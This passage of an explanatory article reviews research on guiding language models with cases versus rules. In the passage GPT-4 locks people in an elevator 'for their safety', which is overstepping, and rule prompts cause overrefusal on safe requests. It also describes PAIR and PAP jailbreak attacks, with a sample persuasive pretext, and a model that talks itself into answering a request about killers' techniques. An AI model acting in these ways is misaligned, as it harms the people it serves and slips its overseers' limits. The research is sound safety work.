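The first test added text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. One version contained detailed rules covering 12 kinds of harm. The other contained a short principle, such as respecting social norms and the law, along with example cases. Both versions told the model to analyze the request before answering.

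The models then received 313 harmful requests, either as written or disguised by one of two standard attacks. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewording the request until the target complies. PAP adds a persuasive pretext to the request, such as a claim to be an analyst who needs to know how smugglers move rifles. The table shows how harmful the answers were under attack, on a scale from 0 to 100.

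| Model and attack | Nothing added | Detailed rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 38.4 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 16.5 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAIR | 31.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAP | 35.5 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 69.3 | 41.2 | 38.5 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 40.3 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The cases did better than the rules in every row, and on undisguised requests too. But LLaMA-3-8B was much safer without either. Under PAIR, its score worsened from 38 to 64 with the rules and to 58 with the cases. The larger LLaMA model also became more vulnerable, except with the cases under PAP. Only Deepthought-8B, which is built to reason before it answers, became safer whether it had the rules or the cases.

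The instruction to analyze the request may partly explain this. In one example, LLaMA-3-8B flatly refused to describe the techniques of professional killers. With the detailed rules in its prompt, it wrote an analysis, concluded that the request broke none of them, and answered. The rules included an exception for educational discussion, which may be why it answered. With the short principle, the model also wrote an analysis but still refused.

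Jin and colleagues didn't separately test the instruction to analyze, or test the short principle without cases, so some of the advantage of cases over rules may come from the shorter prompt.

The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that can sound dangerous, such as a request for steps to "eliminate jobs at my company". Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules led the models to focus on words like "eliminate".

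### Training on cases

Next, they trained two of the models on 500 harmful requests, without adding anything to the prompt afterward. Some copies of the models learned to refuse flatly, some learned from analyses based on detailed rules, and some learned from analyses based on the short principle and cases. These are the harm scores under attack:

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
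|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 16.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| Flat refusals | 32.0 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| Detailed rules | 33.9 | 13.6 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| Short principle and cases | 27.5 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

Training on cases again protected models better than training on detailed rules, though by less than two points for Deepthought-8B under PAIR. Models trained on cases also answered more safe requests than those trained on rules. Models trained on flat refusals were the best protected in three of the four columns, but they also refused many safe requests.

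The training data had flaws. Some of the case-based analyses were really flat refusals, and others reasoned their way to a harmful answer. Jin and colleagues therefore developed CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), which uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. For each harmful request, the model writes its own analysis and response, guided by the short principle and cases. The reward is

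$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the model complies} \\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{if it refuses without giving reasons} \\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{if it refuses and gives reasons} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the model to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r - \bar{r} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})\,\bigr]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is a running average of past rewards, which makes learning steadier. The last term measures how far the new model's responses have drifted from the old model's, and $\beta$, set to 0.01, determines how much that drift counts against it. This penalty matters because every training request is harmful. Without it, nothing in the formula would stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

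The next table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests that the models answered. The middle column is for models trained on case-based analyses without reinforcement learning.

| Model and attack | Untrained | Case-based analyses | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4% | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 19.4% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0% | 78.6% | 76.2% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7% | 31.1% | 23.0% |

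CADA also did best on two other sets of harmful requests, and scores on tests of math, reasoning and general knowledge barely changed. The share of safe requests answered rose from 88.0 to 89.1 percent for LLaMA-3-8B (about three more requests out of 250) and from 88.8 to 91.2 percent for Deepthought-8B (about six more). After this training, PAIR still worked on Deepthought-8B three times out of four.

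In this last experiment, reinforcement learning improved on simpler training, but Jin and colleagues didn't apply the same reinforcement learning with detailed rules, so the result doesn't show that cases were the reason. The researchers also supplied the cases and matched them to each kind of harm. No agent retrieved them from a growing store, so retrieval failures couldn't occur. The study is better evidence for reasoning from examples than for searching a memory of past mistakes.

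### Letting precedents decide

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested retrieving past decisions against using written rules. Judges predicted how a particular group would judge a social media post. Three of the groups were Reddit communities deciding which comments to remove, and two were sections of the public rating how toxic a post was. One set of judges worked from the written guidelines. The others saw the 15 most similar past decisions and marked each one as a precedent or not applicable. The precedents then determined the verdict.

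In four of the five groups, precedents beat guidelines by 16 to 23 percentage points when people judged, and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. The comparison somewhat favors precedents, because the goal was to match a group's decisions and the precedents were earlier decisions by the same group. Guidelines often leave out what a community takes for granted.

The human judges also gave their own verdicts after reading the past decisions, which they were free to ignore. In the same four groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those based on guidelines, so the precedents helped people only when they were binding. The pattern was reversed in the fifth group, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Accuracy there rose by 20 points when judges could ignore the precedents, but did not rise significantly when they had to follow them.

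In most agent memory systems, a retrieved case is only advice. If cases were binding, the agent on the servers would decide only whether Case B applies, and if it decided that the case did, the software would archive the logs. The agent would then have less opportunity to justify ignoring the correction.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge and cites the view that a system of precedent must sometimes make judges follow decisions they disagree with. But when several rules fit the past cases equally well, a judge chooses among them by appealing to values such as justice or good policy. Likewise, an agent bound by Case B would still need to know the engineer's reason in order to choose among the lessons that fit the case.

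### Who decides what the right answer is?

The engineer has the authority to correct an agent on the company's servers, but it is less obvious who should decide how a public chatbot answers a legal question. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI companies mostly write these policies themselves, with too little public input or scrutiny.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose that experts and the public build a shared collection of decided cases instead. They tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice:

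1. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data.
2. Twenty legal experts discussed what would affect the right kind of answer. For the game company, this included whether any of the players were children.
3. GPT-4 wrote variations on each question by changing one of these features at a time.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful different kinds of response would be, from a refusal to specific legal advice, and they can edit unclear questions.

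The features the experts named resemble HYPO's dimensions, and the variations show where a small change in the facts should change the answer. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if it leaves out key details or if people don't much care about the outcome. They did not measure whether a model behaves better with such a repository.

People will also disagree about some cases, and an average rating hides this. If two people rate a response 1 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had rated it 3. The later system Spica, which Feng helped develop, keeps every individual rating. For a past scenario $x$ and a response $y$, it measures how far the $n$ members of a group agree:

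$$\mathrm{stability}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\bigl(r_p(x,y) - \bar{r}(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

Here $r_p$ is one person's rating and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. Ratings of 1 and 5 give a stability of −4, and two ratings of 3 give 0. Spica is more likely to retrieve scenarios on which a group agrees and has strong views. In a test, 120 people rated the model's answers only 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than with ordinary similarity search. The gain was 0.16 points for traditionally disadvantaged groups, and the benefit was more even across groups.

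A chatbot can give different groups different answers, but the agent with a full disk has to delete the logs or keep them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends reporting results for subgroups as well as the majority, but accepts that a shared safety policy can't preserve every disagreement. It therefore matters how the group reaches a decision. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), Kuo, Chen and colleagues built a website where people vote on specific cases and write rules to match. It helps them see whether they disagree about a case or only about the wording of a rule. Students in two university courses used it to decide how they could use AI in their coursework. Their rules won more support and consensus than rules from a version of the site that didn't guide users through cases, and the courses adopted the students' rules after some editing.

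### The argument for rules

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists several advantages of clear rules. Rules make a model's behavior more predictable and violations easier to spot. They don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic still relies mainly on explaining its reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to exercise good judgment in new situations.

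*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, puts more weight on rules. It argues that models need laws just as people do, especially as they become smarter. OpenAI's own Model Spec is a collection of principles and rules, each with a stated level of authority.

Written rules can also give notice to the people they affect. Yuval Shany notes in an article on Claude's new constitution that OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic addressed its constitution primarily to Claude. Suzanne Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, complains that the constitution is "about vibes, not rights". A case base gives even less notice than the constitution does. A customer can learn how long the company keeps payment records from a one-line rule, but not from 5,000 incident reports.

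However, a written rule is predictable only if everyone reads it the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When the model was told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

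He and colleagues then had a panel of models judge 5,000 real chatbot conversations against a set of rules. The models agreed significantly more often after the researchers' system reworded the ambiguous rules, and also when the prompt specified how to interpret them. Courts also deal with ambiguity by following earlier rulings on what a rule means. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed whether case law could develop in the same way under Claude's constitution.

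### When should a case become a rule?

Cases and rules can also be used in sequence. A correction could start as a stored case, which takes effect immediately, then become a written rule once there is enough evidence for it, and later become training data. Ripple-down rules instead turn each correction into a narrow rule at once. A general rule needs more evidence because it affects many more situations, and training needs the most because it is the hardest to reverse. None of the studies above tested this whole sequence, but several suggest what to require along the way.

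Courts in some countries give weight to precedent only after a long series of similar decisions, a doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*. Caputo mentions it as possibly useful for AI. For an agent, the decisions in the series have to be independent. If the agent archives logs ten times because it retrieved Case B, those ten records mostly repeat the engineer's one decision.

The number of tests matters too. A rule that is wrong in a share $e$ of situations still passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability

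$$(1-e)^n$$

After 20 passes with no failures, an error rate as high as 14 percent is still just plausible, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 passes with no failures.

If a hazard is rare and serious, the company shouldn't wait for a long series of cases, such as 20 destroyed payment logs, before it writes a rule. In Case B, one correction is enough if someone confirms that the engineer is right about the law, because the law itself is then the evidence for the rule.

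The tests should include situations on both sides of the rule's boundary. "Never delete logs on payments servers" would pass every test on protected logs but fail on the expired logs in Case C. A panel like the one He and colleagues used could check whether different models interpret the rule the same way, but it wouldn't catch this mistake, because the rule is clear but wrong.

As with stored lessons, an engineer should test the new rule by running every model that will use it with and without the rule, and should repeat the test after each round of corrections. McConomy and colleagues describe related work in which an expert repeatedly corrected a system that assesses risks. By the second round, the most common error was overcorrection, with the expert and the system each adjusting too far in response to the other.

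Before a correction goes into training data, someone should separate the lasting part from the part that may change. The habit of checking a file's legal status before deleting it is worth training into a model, but the seven-year retention period is not. The law may change, and deleting Case B from the store would not remove the old number from the weights. The period belongs in a written rule, linked to Case B so that anyone who edits the rule can see why it exists.
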